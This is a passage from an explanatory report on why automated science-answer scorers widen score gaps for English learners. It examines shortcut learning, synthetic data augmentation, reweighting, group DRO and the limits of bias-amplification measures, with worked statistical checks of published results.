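A model can also widen a gap by using group membership as a shortcut. Hall and colleagues tested this with images in which they controlled the link between group and label. They randomly assigned half the classes of CIFAR-100 a positive label and the other half a negative one, then created two groups by inverting the colors of some images. They inverted each positive image with probability ½ − ε and each negative image with probability ½ + ε.

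When ε is 0.3, about 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted. Half of all pictures are inverted at any value of ε, so neither group is rare. However, some combinations of group and label are scarcer, and inverted positives make up only 10% of the data at this setting. Inversion is an easy cue, and a network trained to detect it was right 96% of the time.

Hall and colleagues found no amplification when ε was zero, since there was no bias to amplify. At intermediate values, networks consistently amplified the bias in results averaged over 20 random divisions of the classes.

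Hall and colleagues then followed 50 networks through training, with ε at 0.3. Amplification was strongest in the early passes through the data. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures whose group matched the usual label, but were at first very inaccurate on the exceptions. The researchers think the networks used inversion first because it was the quickest way to reduce the loss, and later learned to recognise the objects.

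To test that explanation, they swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict whether a picture was inverted and the object determined the group. The networks then reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. In another experiment, Hall and colleagues blended two pictures into one, with the label depending on one picture and the group on the other. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint, and increasingly amplified it when the group picture was more prominent than the label picture.

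An easily recognised group seems a weak explanation for the exam result. The linear classifier that recognised English learners' answers had an area under the curve of 0.79 to 0.83, while Wang and colleagues' scorer chose the correct one of three scores 89% to 94% of the time. These measures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the score is easier to recognise than the group. Hall and colleagues' networks tended to reduce bias when the group was harder to recognise than the correct label.

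For a fairer comparison, an analyst could train BERT twice on the same 1,400 answers, once to predict the group and once to predict whether the answer has the top score, then compare the areas under the curve. The analyst could also correct the grammar and spelling in some of the English learners' test answers and have the model score them again. If raters agree that the science is unchanged but the model's scores rise, the model is responding to phrasing. That result would show how the gap widens, but not whether more examples would fix it.

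### Model size, training data and training time

The same image experiments show that a developer's choices can change amplification even when the data stay fixed. Hall and colleagues varied their networks' depth from 8 to 110 layers, their width from 4 to 64 channels, and their weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. In each case, the least and most flexible networks amplified bias more than those in between. The researchers suggest that a small network relies on the easy cue because it can learn little else, while a large one can use both the object and the cue.

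A weight decay of 0.00019 gave the highest accuracy, but one of 0.00052 gave the least amplification. Choosing a model by validation accuracy, as Wang and colleagues did, can therefore leave some avoidable amplification.

Model size can also mean either depth or number of parameters. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes image generators trained on 90% sixes and 10% nines. A generator with two encoding blocks roughly reproduced those proportions, while deeper ones exaggerated them. Another two-block generator, with almost as many parameters as the six-block one, behaved much like the smaller two-block one, so the exaggeration depended on depth rather than the number of parameters. To check the exam scorer, an analyst would train versions of BERT with different depths and widths on the same answers, using enough random seeds for each, and compare their BiasAmp.

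#### Very small training sets

The effect of training set size is particularly relevant to rarity. Hall and colleagues trained networks on stratified samples as small as 10% of the training set. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller samples, so every network made the same number of updates. As the training set shrank, accuracy fell steadily, while amplification rose at first but fell again when the set became very small.

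They suspect that a network trained on so few examples learns accidental patterns and never learns the bias it could amplify. Ordinary errors, which tend to narrow the gap, may also contribute.

Wang and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on the full exam data, so their experiment can't show whether scarcity increased the widening. If the exam followed the pattern in the image experiments, a very small sample could have reduced it. But BERT has already learned much about language before it is trained on any exam answers, so 1,400 answers may not be a very small sample in the same sense.

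The missing comparison is easy to run because the full data exist. An analyst would train on 1%, 10% and 100% of the answers, keeping the mix of groups and scores the same. If BiasAmp fell as the training set grew, that would suggest a shortage of examples, either from the rare subgroup or in general. If BiasAmp stayed the same, the subgroup's small share of the average loss or the rounding of probabilities would be more likely causes.

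#### Stopping too early

Training time also affects amplification. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, amplification declined after an early peak and rose slightly each time they lowered the learning rate. Bell and Sagun saw a similar pattern in *k*, which peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then levelled off a little above 1. But longer training is not a safe remedy in general, because the results of Bachoc and colleagues are in tension with those of Subramonian and colleagues.

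To check whether the exam scorer's stopping rule ends training too soon for English learners, an analyst would switch off early stopping, save the model after each of the 20 passes and plot its BiasAmp on the validation set. A clear fall after the usual stopping point would suggest that the stopping rule contributes to the amplification. The analyst would also plot the miss rate, because extra upgrades can lower BiasAmp too.

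### Which check fits which cause

Several causes can act at once, so finding one does not rule out the others. The table lists the checks roughly in order of how much work they take.

| Possible cause | Check | Result if this is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding probabilities to decisions | Compare the gaps in average probabilities, in predictions and in the raters' scores | The probability gap is close to the raters' gap, and the prediction gap is wider |
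| Threshold in the wrong place | Reset it on the validation set so that the total number of high scores matches the raters' | BiasAmp falls towards zero on the test set |
| Stopping too early | Compute BiasAmp and the miss rates after every pass | Both BiasAmp and the rare group's miss rate fall after the usual stopping point |
| Group easier to recognise than the score | Train the same model to predict the group, and compare with predicting the score | The group is easier to predict, and amplification is strongest early in training |
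| Model size or depth | Train several sizes on the same data | BiasAmp changes with size although the data are the same |
| Too few training examples overall | Train on more data with the same mix of groups and scores | BiasAmp falls although the rare subgroup's share is unchanged |
| One model for groups that differ | Train shared and separate models on equal numbers from each group, with the same mix of scores | The shared model has a wider gap in miss rates than the separate models |
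| One group's answers harder to score | Use the same separate models | The gap in miss rates remains even with separate models |

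## Adding data or weight for the rare group

If a shortage of top-scoring English learners widens the gap, adding more of their answers should narrow it. A developer can add real or artificial answers, or give the existing ones more weight in training. Either change can be a useful remedy whatever the reason it works, but it tests the cause only if nothing except the amount or weight of the rare-group data changes. Most of the experiments on this question also change something else.

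### Twenty extra answers

Wang and colleagues added 20 top-scoring answers from English learners to the small training sample for each question. The samples already held between about 5 and 26 such answers, so the supply grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 5. The validation and test sets stayed the same. They obtained the 20 answers in four ways:

- Real answers came from the 99% of the training portion that they had set aside. They call these oracle data, since a developer would not normally have them.
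- Copies came from drawing at random, with replacement, from the few such answers already in the sample. This is oversampling.
- Paraphrases of the same few answers came from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI.
- Synthetic answers came from their own method, BRIDGE.

BRIDGE uses GPT-4o to rewrite the scientific content of a strong answer by another student in the phrasing of an English learner's lower-scoring answer. Both kinds of answer are plentiful even when top-scoring answers by English learners are rare. For the soup question, GPT-4o might turn "Thermal energy is transferred through the metal by conduction" into something like "The hot energy go through the metal by conduction". A second model, the discriminator, is trained on a mixture of real and synthetic answers to estimate the probability that a student wrote a given text. Wang and colleagues keep only the candidates with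 an estimated probability above 0.6 and add them to the training set as top-scoring answers by English learners.

The table gives the average BiasAmp over ten seeds.

| Question | No extra answers | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 | 0.0107 | 0.0082 | −0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0088 | 0.0121 | 0.0132 | 0.0097 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0034 | 0.0036 | 0.0075 | 0.0031 |
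| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0170 | 0.0200 | 0.0223 | 0.0170 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0131 | 0.0119 | 0.0142 | 0.0050 |
| Average | 0.0119 | 0.0090 | 0.0117 | 0.0131 | 0.0067 |

Adding real answers removed about three quarters of the widening of the gap on Question 1, a third on Question 2 and half on Question 3. They had almost no effect on Question 5, and on Question 4 the gap was slightly wider with them than without. Copies and paraphrases made no difference on average. BRIDGE did better than real answers on Questions 1 and 5 and about the same on the others.

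Overall accuracy barely changed. With BRIDGE, the change ranged from −0.10 to +0.21 percentage points across the five questions, and copies gave the highest accuracy on all of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fairness gains did not reduce performance. That seems right, but better or worse results for top-scoring English learners could hardly change overall accuracy, because these students write only about 0.5% of the answers. A scorer that stopped missing a quarter of those answers would gain about 0.1 percentage points.

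### Checking the claimed gains

Wang and colleagues write that the reductions with BRIDGE are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.01, on questions with larger initial amplification, and name Questions 1 and 5 as examples. They do not name the test. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check, which treats the runs with and without extra answers as independent:

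*t* = reduction / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/10),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard deviations over seeds. For BRIDGE on Question 5, the reduction is 0.0135 − 0.0050 = 0.0085, and the standard deviations are 0.0102 and 0.0087, so *t* is 0.0085/0.0042, or about 2.0. A two-sided p-value below 0.01 needs about 2.9.

| Question | Reduction with real answers | *t* | Reduction with BRIDGE | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
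| 1 | 0.0072 | 1.8 | 0.0111 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.0044 | 1.7 | 0.0035 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.8 | 0.0042 | 1.3 |
| 4 | −0.0014 | −0.3 | −0.0014 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.0085 | 2.0 |

The claim holds for Question 1 but not for Question 5, where the two-sided p-value is about 0.06. A paired test could still have given a p-value below 0.01. If the test was one-sided, this would require a correlation of about 0.5 across seeds between the results with and without BRIDGE, which is possible if each seed had its own training sample.

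The claim might instead refer to the gap in average scores, which Wang and colleagues also report. Question 1 has by far the largest initial gap but only the fourth-largest BiasAmp. But the check gives much the same result for the score gap. BRIDGE cut the gap on Question 5 from 0.0134 to 0.0009, a 93% reduction, and *t* is only 1.7.

The failures are uncertain too. On Question 4, BiasAmp was 28% higher with copies and 43% higher with paraphrases. Wang and colleagues call these adverse effects, but the *t* values are 1.0 and 1.5, so chance could easily explain both.

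BRIDGE reduced BiasAmp by 0.0052 on average over the five questions, with a standard error over seeds of 0.0016, so it probably narrows the gap on these questions. It is less clear whether it would do so on other questions, because a *t*-test on the five reductions gives a p-value of about 0.07.

For the real answers, the average reduction was 0.0029, with a standard error of 0.0018. The 95% interval runs from about −0.0006 to 0.0064, so the data are compatible with no effect and with removing half the widening. This is the most direct test of whether rarity is the cause, and it is inconclusive.

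Wang and colleagues have the additional data that would settle this. The reserved pool should contain between about 500 and 2,500 top-scoring answers from English learners per question. An analyst could add 20, 50, 100 and 200 of them to the training data and see whether BiasAmp keeps falling. If adding 200 answers did not change BiasAmp on Question 4, a shortage of such answers would be a poor explanation for the result on that question.

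### What the extra answers change

Adding only top-scoring answers from English learners relieves a shortage, but it also raises how often English learners get the top score in the training data. That alone makes a model give higher scores to answers that look like theirs.

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, work out the size of this effect for an ideal classifier with unlimited data. They measure fairness by the gap in true positive rates. In their formula for balancing the rates of two groups, the shift at any point depends on ω, the rare group's share of the positive cases that look like the case in question. The same algebra covers a fixed number of extra answers. If the training set has *k* top-scoring answers from English learners and someone adds *m* more of the same kind, the odds of a top score for a given answer are multiplied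 by

1 + (*m*/*k*) × ω.

With 7 existing answers and 20 new ones, *m*/*k* is 2.86. The table shows the effect on an answer that the model had given a 30% probability of the top score.

| Share of similar top-scoring answers that English learners wrote (ω) | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30% |
| 3% | 1.09 | 32% |
| 50% | 2.43 | 51% |
| 100% | 3.86 | 62% |

An answer phrased in a way only English learners use goes from a clear "no" to a fairly clear "yes" for the top score. The shift applies to every answer with that phrasing, including those that do not deserve the top score. Some of the reduction in BiasAmp could therefore come from giving more undeserved top scores rather than from missing fewer deserving answers.

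The formula also suggests why synthetic answers might work better than real ones. English learners who earn the top score may often write much like other students, so real examples would mostly have a small ω and change little. BRIDGE gives its answers English learners' phrasing, which makes ω large. Wang and colleagues instead argue that combining typical strong content with English learners' phrasing helps the model separate language from quality more clearly than natural answers do. Both explanations fit the results, but if the first is right, the synthetic answers work partly by making the scorer lenient.

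A cleaner test would add English learners' answers in their natural mix of scores. About 4% of these answers get the top score, so an analyst would need to add about 500 to get 20 more top-scoring ones, and the reserved pool could easily supply them. Ma and colleagues show that raising a group's share in this way shifts the ideal classifier only where people from the two groups have the same features but different chances of a positive label. Exam raters should give identical answers identical scores, whoever wrote them. If they do, the shift would be close to zero, and any improvement would have to come from better learning.

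Ma and colleagues also prove that full balancing, which enlarges every combination of group and label to match the largest, narrows the gap in true positive rates under certain conditions. One is that the rare group is overrepresented among the deserving cases just below the decision boundary. Another is that it still has the lower true positive rate after balancing, so the gap has not reversed.

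Full balancing would change the exam data drastically. If a fifth of the other students in the 1,400-answer sample earned the top score, the largest combination would be their 961 lower-scoring answers. Bringing every combination up to that size would add about 2,400 synthetic answers, about 950 of them modelled on seven real ones. Ma and colleagues recognise that exact balance may not be best in practice. Their procedure tries different amounts of synthetic data for each combination, checks them on real validation data, and picks the amounts that give the smallest estimated gap while keeping accuracy above a set level.

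### Can a generator separate content from phrasing?

BRIDGE assumes that an answer consists of scientific content, which determines the score, and a style, which reflects the student's group. Wang and colleagues support this with the classifier that distinguished English learners' answers from other students' answers with the same score. They argue that because the scores match, any remaining differences in content should average out, so the classifier must be detecting style.

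That inference is weak on a scale with only three scores. Two answers can both earn 1 point with different amounts of correct science, and nothing guarantees that the differences average out between groups. Some features also involve both language and scientific content. "Conduction" is technical vocabulary, but it may also be the idea that earns the points. If GPT-4o replaces it with "go in the spoon" to match an English learner's phrasing, the new answer might no longer deserve 2 points. It would still be labeled 2, because the discriminator checks whether a text sounds like a student, not whether it is correct.

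Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, examined how well understanding of physics can be separated from language in real answers. They used 116 explanations by ninth-graders in Hamburg of why one astronaut can hear another in space only when their helmets touch. An expert rated the physics on a scale of 0 to 2, and separately rated vocabulary and sentence structure. A second expert rated about a third of the answers and agreed closely on both scales, so trained people can tell content from language. But the two ratings correlated at 0.50, meaning that students who understood the physics also tended to write better.

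Feser and Tschisgale then scored the answers with nine machine-learning systems trained on the expert's scores and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which received only the scoring rules. All eleven were more likely to underrate the physics in answers with weaker language. Each one-point drop in language quality, on a scale of 0 to 4, was associated with 1.3 to 3.9 times higher odds of an underestimate, after adjusting for the expert's physics score. The association was significant at the 0.05 level for only five systems, and the agreement among all eleven is weaker evidence than it looks because they scored the same small set of answers.

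Nobody trained the two language models on these students' answers, so an imbalance in a set of scored answers cannot explain their errors. Feser and Tschisgale note that teachers show a similar bias, and suggest that the task itself is difficult because a reader can only infer understanding from language. If so, adding examples might reduce the problem without removing it. Human raters may also share the bias, in which case the labels that BRIDGE copies would contain it too.

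Wang and colleagues acknowledge that content and style may not be separable when language is part of what a test measures, as in essays. The quality of their synthetic answers also varies. On Question 3, manual spot-checks suggested that fewer were good, and BiasAmp was 0.0073 with no extra answers, 0.0071 with unfiltered synthetic answers, and 0.0031 when the discriminator filtered them. On Question 1, the discriminator cut the mean score gap from 0.0154 to 0.0079, but on Questions 2 and 5 it made almost no difference. The standard deviations over seeds on Questions 1 and 3 are larger than these improvements, so the evidence that filtering helps is weak.

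The amount of real data seems to matter as well. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes disease classifiers trained on real image slices plus 40,000 synthetic ones, balanced across demographic groups. The classifiers were scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With all 58,499 real slices, adding the synthetic ones raised the worst-off subgroup's score from 0.17 to 0.33. With only 500 real slices, the synthetic images made the classifier worse because their flaws outweighed the little real information. They began to improve average performance at around 20,000 real slices. The exam experiment added only 20 synthetic answers to 1,400 real ones, so it probably avoided this problem, but a developer who tried full balancing might not.

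### Other evidence on the training mix

Guo and colleagues changed the mix far more than Wang and colleagues did, by training some models without any English learners. Even then, the gap in average scores did not widen significantly on questions of any size. On the largest questions, going from no English learners to the natural mix changed the gap by only 0.006 points on a two-point scale. Guo and colleagues concluded that bias was a concern only for the smallest questions, where the gap narrowed.

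A scorer can favour the group one would expect it to harm. Andersen, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring*, tested several scoring methods on German answers to reading questions from PISA 2015, an international test of 15-year-olds. The most accurate method showed no discernible difference between boys and girls. Students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home got significantly higher automatic scores than their performance warranted, though the bias was minor.

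The scoring system recognised incorrect answers less reliably than correct ones, so groups that gave more incorrect answers received more undeserved credit. Equal error rates would narrow the gap on the California exam in the same way. The differences were most evident on individual questions. Andersen and colleagues list scoring accuracy, student performance, difficulty and the linguistic diversity of the answers among the factors that promote unfairness. Adding data from a rare group cannot be a general remedy if the group already gets too much credit.

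Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, adapted a language model with 480 essays and used it to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, written by people with 11 different first languages. Among essays in the same proficiency band, those by speakers of European languages consistently received higher scores than those by speakers of East Asian languages. Here too, the mix of training essays did not explain the gap, so rebalancing them would probably not remove it.

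### Giving rare examples more weight

A developer who cannot get more answers can increase the influence of the ones available. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for rare groups. The usual choice is

weight = (share the group should have) / (share it has in the training data).

If top-scoring English learners are 0.5% of the answers and the developer wants them to count for half, each of their answers gets a weight of 100, and every other answer gets about 0.5. Oversampling is a rough form of weighting. Drawing 20 copies from seven answers gives each of the seven an average weight of about 3.9 but shows the model no new phrasing, which may be why copies achieved so little.

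Large weights on a few examples also make the fitted model depend heavily on which examples happened to be in the sample. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, calculate the cost for a linear regression. The two groups follow the same line except that one sits higher by a constant, and the model does not see the group. Let *p* be the share of the total weight given to the rare group, *p*_tr its share of the *n* training examples, and *p*_te its share in the population that matters to the developer. For large samples, the expected squared error is approximately the sum of three terms:

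- bias: [*p*_te(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*_te)*p*²] × (difference between the groups)²
- variance: σ² × [*p*²/*p*_tr + (1 − *p*)²/(1 − *p*_tr)] × (number of coefficients)/*n*
- noise that no model can remove: σ²

This calculation assumes 1,400 examples with 0.5% from the rare group, a difference of 1 between the groups, a noise variance of 1 and ten coefficients. It also assumes that both groups matter equally. The table leaves out the noise term.

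| Weight on the rare group (*p*) | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no reweighting) | 0.495 | 0.007 | 0.502 |
| 21% (best choice) | 0.335 | 0.066 | 0.402 |
| 50% (equal weight) | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.609 |

Equal weight gives the least bias, but it makes the variance 50 times as large, as though the sample had 28 examples instead of 1,400. The total error is higher than without reweighting. With 140,000 examples and the same 0.5% share, the best choice would be to give the rare group 49% of the weight, so equal weight would be almost ideal. These figures are only illustrative, and a formula for large samples is a rough guide when the rare group has seven members, but larger models have the same tradeoff between bias and variance.

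Holstege and colleagues therefore choose the weights by testing them on held-out data while they fit the model. They applied this to several weighting methods, retraining only the last layer of image and language networks. It generally improved accuracy on average and for the group with the lowest accuracy, and helped most when the training set or the minority was small. But the held-out data have to include the rare group. The exam study's validation sets each contain more than a hundred top-scoring English learners, whereas a company with ten such answers would have only two or three to choose the weights with.

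### Training for the worst-off group

Another option is to change the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the highest average loss of any group:

minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

In practice, training keeps raising the weight of the groups that currently have high losses. If the scorer does badly on top-scoring English learners, their weight rises until the scorer improves on them or another group has the highest loss.

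A powerful model can satisfy this objective by memorising the rare examples, which brings their loss close to zero and lowers their weight again. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on big parameters, and early stopping. In the exam setting, the stopping rule would have to use the rare subgroup's results rather than overall accuracy.

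The few training examples may also differ from the rare group the model is later used on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the make-up of the minority group between training and testing. Most existing methods lost a lot of accuracy on the worst-off group, and one that had been slightly ahead on the original data fell by about 34.7%. Seven answers by English learners are unlikely to cover the phrasing of students with many different first languages, so a similar loss seems likely on the exam.

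Weighting individual examples instead of whole groups may help a little. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that does this and retrains only the last layer. On average, its worst-group accuracy was 1.0 point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. It also outperformed group DRO, although group DRO needs more labels. Nobody has tried any of these methods on the exam data, so there is no BiasAmp value for comparing them with BRIDGE.

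### Which subgroup to help

All of these methods require someone to define the groups, and the obvious definition can be wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray model that performed better on one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had them in different proportions.

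Alloula and colleagues built four data sets, three of images and one of online comments. In each, a misleading cue matched the correct label in 95% of the training examples for one group and 80% for the other. In the test data, the cue was unrelated to the label. They applied two methods, group DRO and resampling (which draws equally from every subgroup), with many definitions of the subgroups and three random seeds for each. The table shows accuracy for the two groups, averaged over both methods.

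| Subgroups used for mitigation | Accuracy, worse-off group | Accuracy gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Group | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Group and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue, group and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Using the groups that showed the gap worked no better than using random groups. The groups were already equal in size, so balancing them left the cue matching the label in 87.5% of cases. Balancing the combinations of cue and label reduced that to 50%, so the cue no longer helped predict the label. Across different definitions of the subgroups, how closely the reweighted training data could match the unbiased test data predicted performance well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97. The two methods still beat ordinary training when more than 10% of the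 subgroup labels were wrong.

These experiments concern misleading cues, and Alloula and colleagues list underrepresentation among the kinds of bias they did not study. The exam may involve both. If the scorer has learned to treat typical phrasing as a sign of a good answer, the cue is phrasing, and English-learner status is only a proxy for it. Suppose five of the seven top-scoring English learners in a training sample write much like other students. Five sevenths of any extra weight given to these seven then goes to answers the scorer probably already gets right. Some top-scoring answers with unusual phrasing get no extra weight because they come from students outside the group, perhaps including recently reclassified former English learners.

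A developer could instead use a classifier like the one Wang and colleagues trained to rank all top-scoring answers by how closely their phrasing resembles that of English learners, then give extra weight to the closest ones, whoever wrote them. This would enlarge the rare subgroup without collecting or generating new answers. The developer would still judge success by comparing English learners with other students on BiasAmp and miss rates.

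## What the measures leave out

A scorer can treat English learners unfairly even if its BiasAmp is zero in every training run and on a large test set. The measure compares the scorer with human raters, so it cannot detect a mistake that both make.

### When the human raters are wrong

Suppose the raters in the worked example with 1,000 English learners and 6,000 other students were too harsh on English learners. They gave 80 of them a high score, but a panel of experts who looked only at the science would have given a high score to 100. For the other students, the panel would have agreed with the raters' rate of 30%. Based on what the students know, the gap should then be 20 percentage points, but the raters' gap is 22.

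| Scorer | Gap in high scores | BiasAmp against the raters | BiasAmp against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters exactly | 0.220 | 0 | +0.020 |
| The model in the worked example | 0.237 | +0.017 | +0.037 |
| Agrees with the experts | 0.200 | −0.020 | 0 |

The scorer that copies the raters gets a perfect result, and the one that treats English learners correctly seems to favour them.

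Raters can be biased in this way. ETS, which runs the California exam, lists stereotyping among human scoring errors, along with the "halo effect", in which one feature of an essay affects a rater's view of the whole. A rater who notices poor grammar could therefore unintentionally mark down the science. Testing companies check raters mostly by how often they agree, but two raters with the same bias will agree. In *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, the Center for Assessment admits that testers rely partly on faith that their procedures control such bias.

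Rescoring answers can show whether a machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right, according to the official opinion in a dispute over Texas test scores. The Dallas school district had asked for thousands of tests to be rescored, and about a third of the scores went up (Longview News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*).

Evidence on how often raters underrate English learners is mixed. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang, in which an automated system for scoring writing added no new bias against English learners but replicated the bias in the human scores. They also cite Reed and Mercer (2022), who used teachers' and expert raters' scores to predict results on a later writing test and found no evidence of bias. This approach is useful because it checks the scores against a separate test instead of more scores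 of the same answers, but it will miss any bias that the later test shares.

The grammar check suggested earlier for the scorer would also work on raters. If raters gave grammar-corrected copies of answers higher marks than the originals, they would be responding to language, since the science is the same.

### Risk scores and pronouns

Wang and Russakovsky give two examples of their own measure failing as a test of fairness. The first is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. They compared two racial groups at many thresholds for "high risk". Bias amplification was close to zero at almost all of them, but the groups' false positive rates differed greatly at every realistic threshold. The false positive rate is the share of people not arrested again whom the tool had marked as high risk.

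This happens because the groups have different rates of new arrests. The table shows a made-up tool that marks exactly as many people in each group as the police later arrest. Of the people it marks, 60% are later arrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Marked high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Marked high risk and arrested again | 300 | 180 |
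| Marked high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The arrest rate and the rate of high-risk predictions both differ by 20 percentage points between the groups, so the model does not amplify the gap. It also misses 40% of the people who are arrested in each group. But among people who are not arrested, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to be marked as high risk.

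The labels are a problem here too, because arrest records reflect where and whom the police chose to arrest, and nobody can know when the prediction is made what a defendant will do. Wang and Russakovsky note that one could call a risk tool with no amplification necessarily unfair, because it perpetuates past biases.

Their second example has no correct labels. They had FitBERT, a version of BERT that fills in blanks in sentences, choose pronouns for occupations and occupations for pronouns. "The [blank] went on a walk" has no true answer, so they had to choose what to compare the model with, and they tried four references on the same outputs.

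| Reference | Amplification from occupation to pronoun | Amplification from pronoun to occupation |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common | +0.137 | +0.008 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally common | +0.091 | +0.006 |
| How often the words occur together in English Wikipedia | +0.037 | 0.000 |
| The US workforce in 2016 | −0.125 | −0.009 |

The sign of the gap can depend on the baseline. If a model chose "he" for some occupation 70% of the time, it would be 20 points above an even split but 10 points below a workforce that is 80% men. FitBERT also leaned towards "he" overall. Compared with the workforce data, this widened the gap for some occupations and narrowed it for others, and averaging over occupations largely hides these differences.

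Wang and Russakovsky conclude that BiasAmp suits tasks where the labels contain a known truth and the goal is to match them. One of their examples is detecting automated accounts on social media, where a detector may be biased against names from certain regions. Scoring short science answers is much closer to detecting these accounts than to predicting arrests. The answer is already complete when the rater reads it, a rubric defines what earns the points, and a scorer is supposed to match a careful rater. So BiasAmp is a reasonable measure for the exam, as long as someone has checked the raters.

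### Twelve top scores in a thousand

Wang and colleagues found an average BiasAmp of 0.0119. Among 1,000 English learners and 1,000 other students, that means the difference in the number of top scores grows by about 12.

If the whole change came from English learners losing points, 12 of the roughly 38 per 1,000 who earn the top score on the median question would lose that score, or nearly a third. On a question with 30,000 answers from English learners, that would be about 360 students. If the whole change came from extra top scores for other students, no English learner would lose a point, although some would look worse by comparison.

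BiasAmp also doesn't show whether the same students lose points repeatedly. Suppose an exam has ten written questions, and on each question 12 of 1,000 English learners lose a point. This could mean that 120 students lose one point each, or that the same 12 students lose ten. The second is more worrying, and it is plausible if the scorer reacts to writing style, because students carry their style from question to question. Checking this requires linking each student's answers across questions.

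*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) examines an English test that helps decide whether schoolchildren need language support. The test's reading and writing sections together had 43 points, so one point was about 2% of the total. Losing one point would not change the result for most students, but it could for the few close to a cut-off.

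Texas has had a public argument about such consequences. The state redesigned its English-proficiency test, TELPAS, and introduced automated scoring. *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024), an analysis by The Texas Tribune, found that the average number of passing scores in speaking then fell. A state spokesperson replied that such changes are not uncommon when scoring becomes standardised. Because the test and the scoring changed together, we can't tell from the drop which was responsible, and a machine that is stricter than the old raters isn't necessarily wrong.

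The effect on students also depends on what happens to a score after the model produces it. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a system for the state's reading and writing tests in which people score more than a quarter of the answers, and their score is final. These include a random sample of about 10% and answers where the machine has low confidence in its own score. If a model has low confidence when it scores unusual phrasing, sending those answers to people could correct the scores of many English learners it would otherwise mark down, but this would not help if the model were confidently wrong.

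### What testing organisations tolerate

Most testing organisations start from guidelines by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which treat the consequences for subgroups as an essential part of the evidence. According to Casabianca and colleagues, three of its rules of thumb are in wide use:

- The quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70. Kappa is a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and this version penalises large disagreements more heavily.
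- It should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

The Texas agency applies similar limits, and also requires that the machine's rate of exact agreement with human scores be no more than 5.25 points below the rate between two raters. It checks these limits separately for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White students, for economically disadvantaged students and for "emergent bilingual" students, its term for English learners. Emergent bilingual students wrote about 23% of the sampled answers. Of the eight short-answer questions worth 2 points, one failed the exact-agreement limit for emergent bilingual students, and one failed for boys. On average, though, the machine agreed with the human score on 78.4% of emergent bilingual students' answers to these questions, while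 two human raters agreed on 75.6%, and the average machine and human scores differed by 0.02 standard deviations.

This is good evidence that the Texas scorer treats the group as a whole much as human raters do, but weak evidence about how it treats the group's best writers. Suppose that human raters give 70% of English learners 0 points, 26% of them 1 point and 4% of them 2 points, and that a scorer copies the raters except that it never gives an English learner more than 1 point.

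- Exact agreement is 96%.
- The average score falls by 0.04 points. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.51, so the difference is 0.08 standard deviations, about half the limit.
- Kappa is 1 − 0.04/0.516, or about 0.92. The 0.04 is the average squared disagreement, and the 0.516 is what it would be if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

This scorer misses every top-scoring English learner, yet it would comfortably pass all these limits unless human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly. It would also pass the stricter limit of 0.10 on the standardised difference, used to flag bias in a 2023 competition to score mathematics answers from NAEP, a US national assessment. In a summary of that competition, IES, the federal education research agency, recommends deciding question by question whether to use automated scoring, and including fairness analyses. This is sensible, but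 an analysis of group averages would not reveal this scorer's failure on any question.

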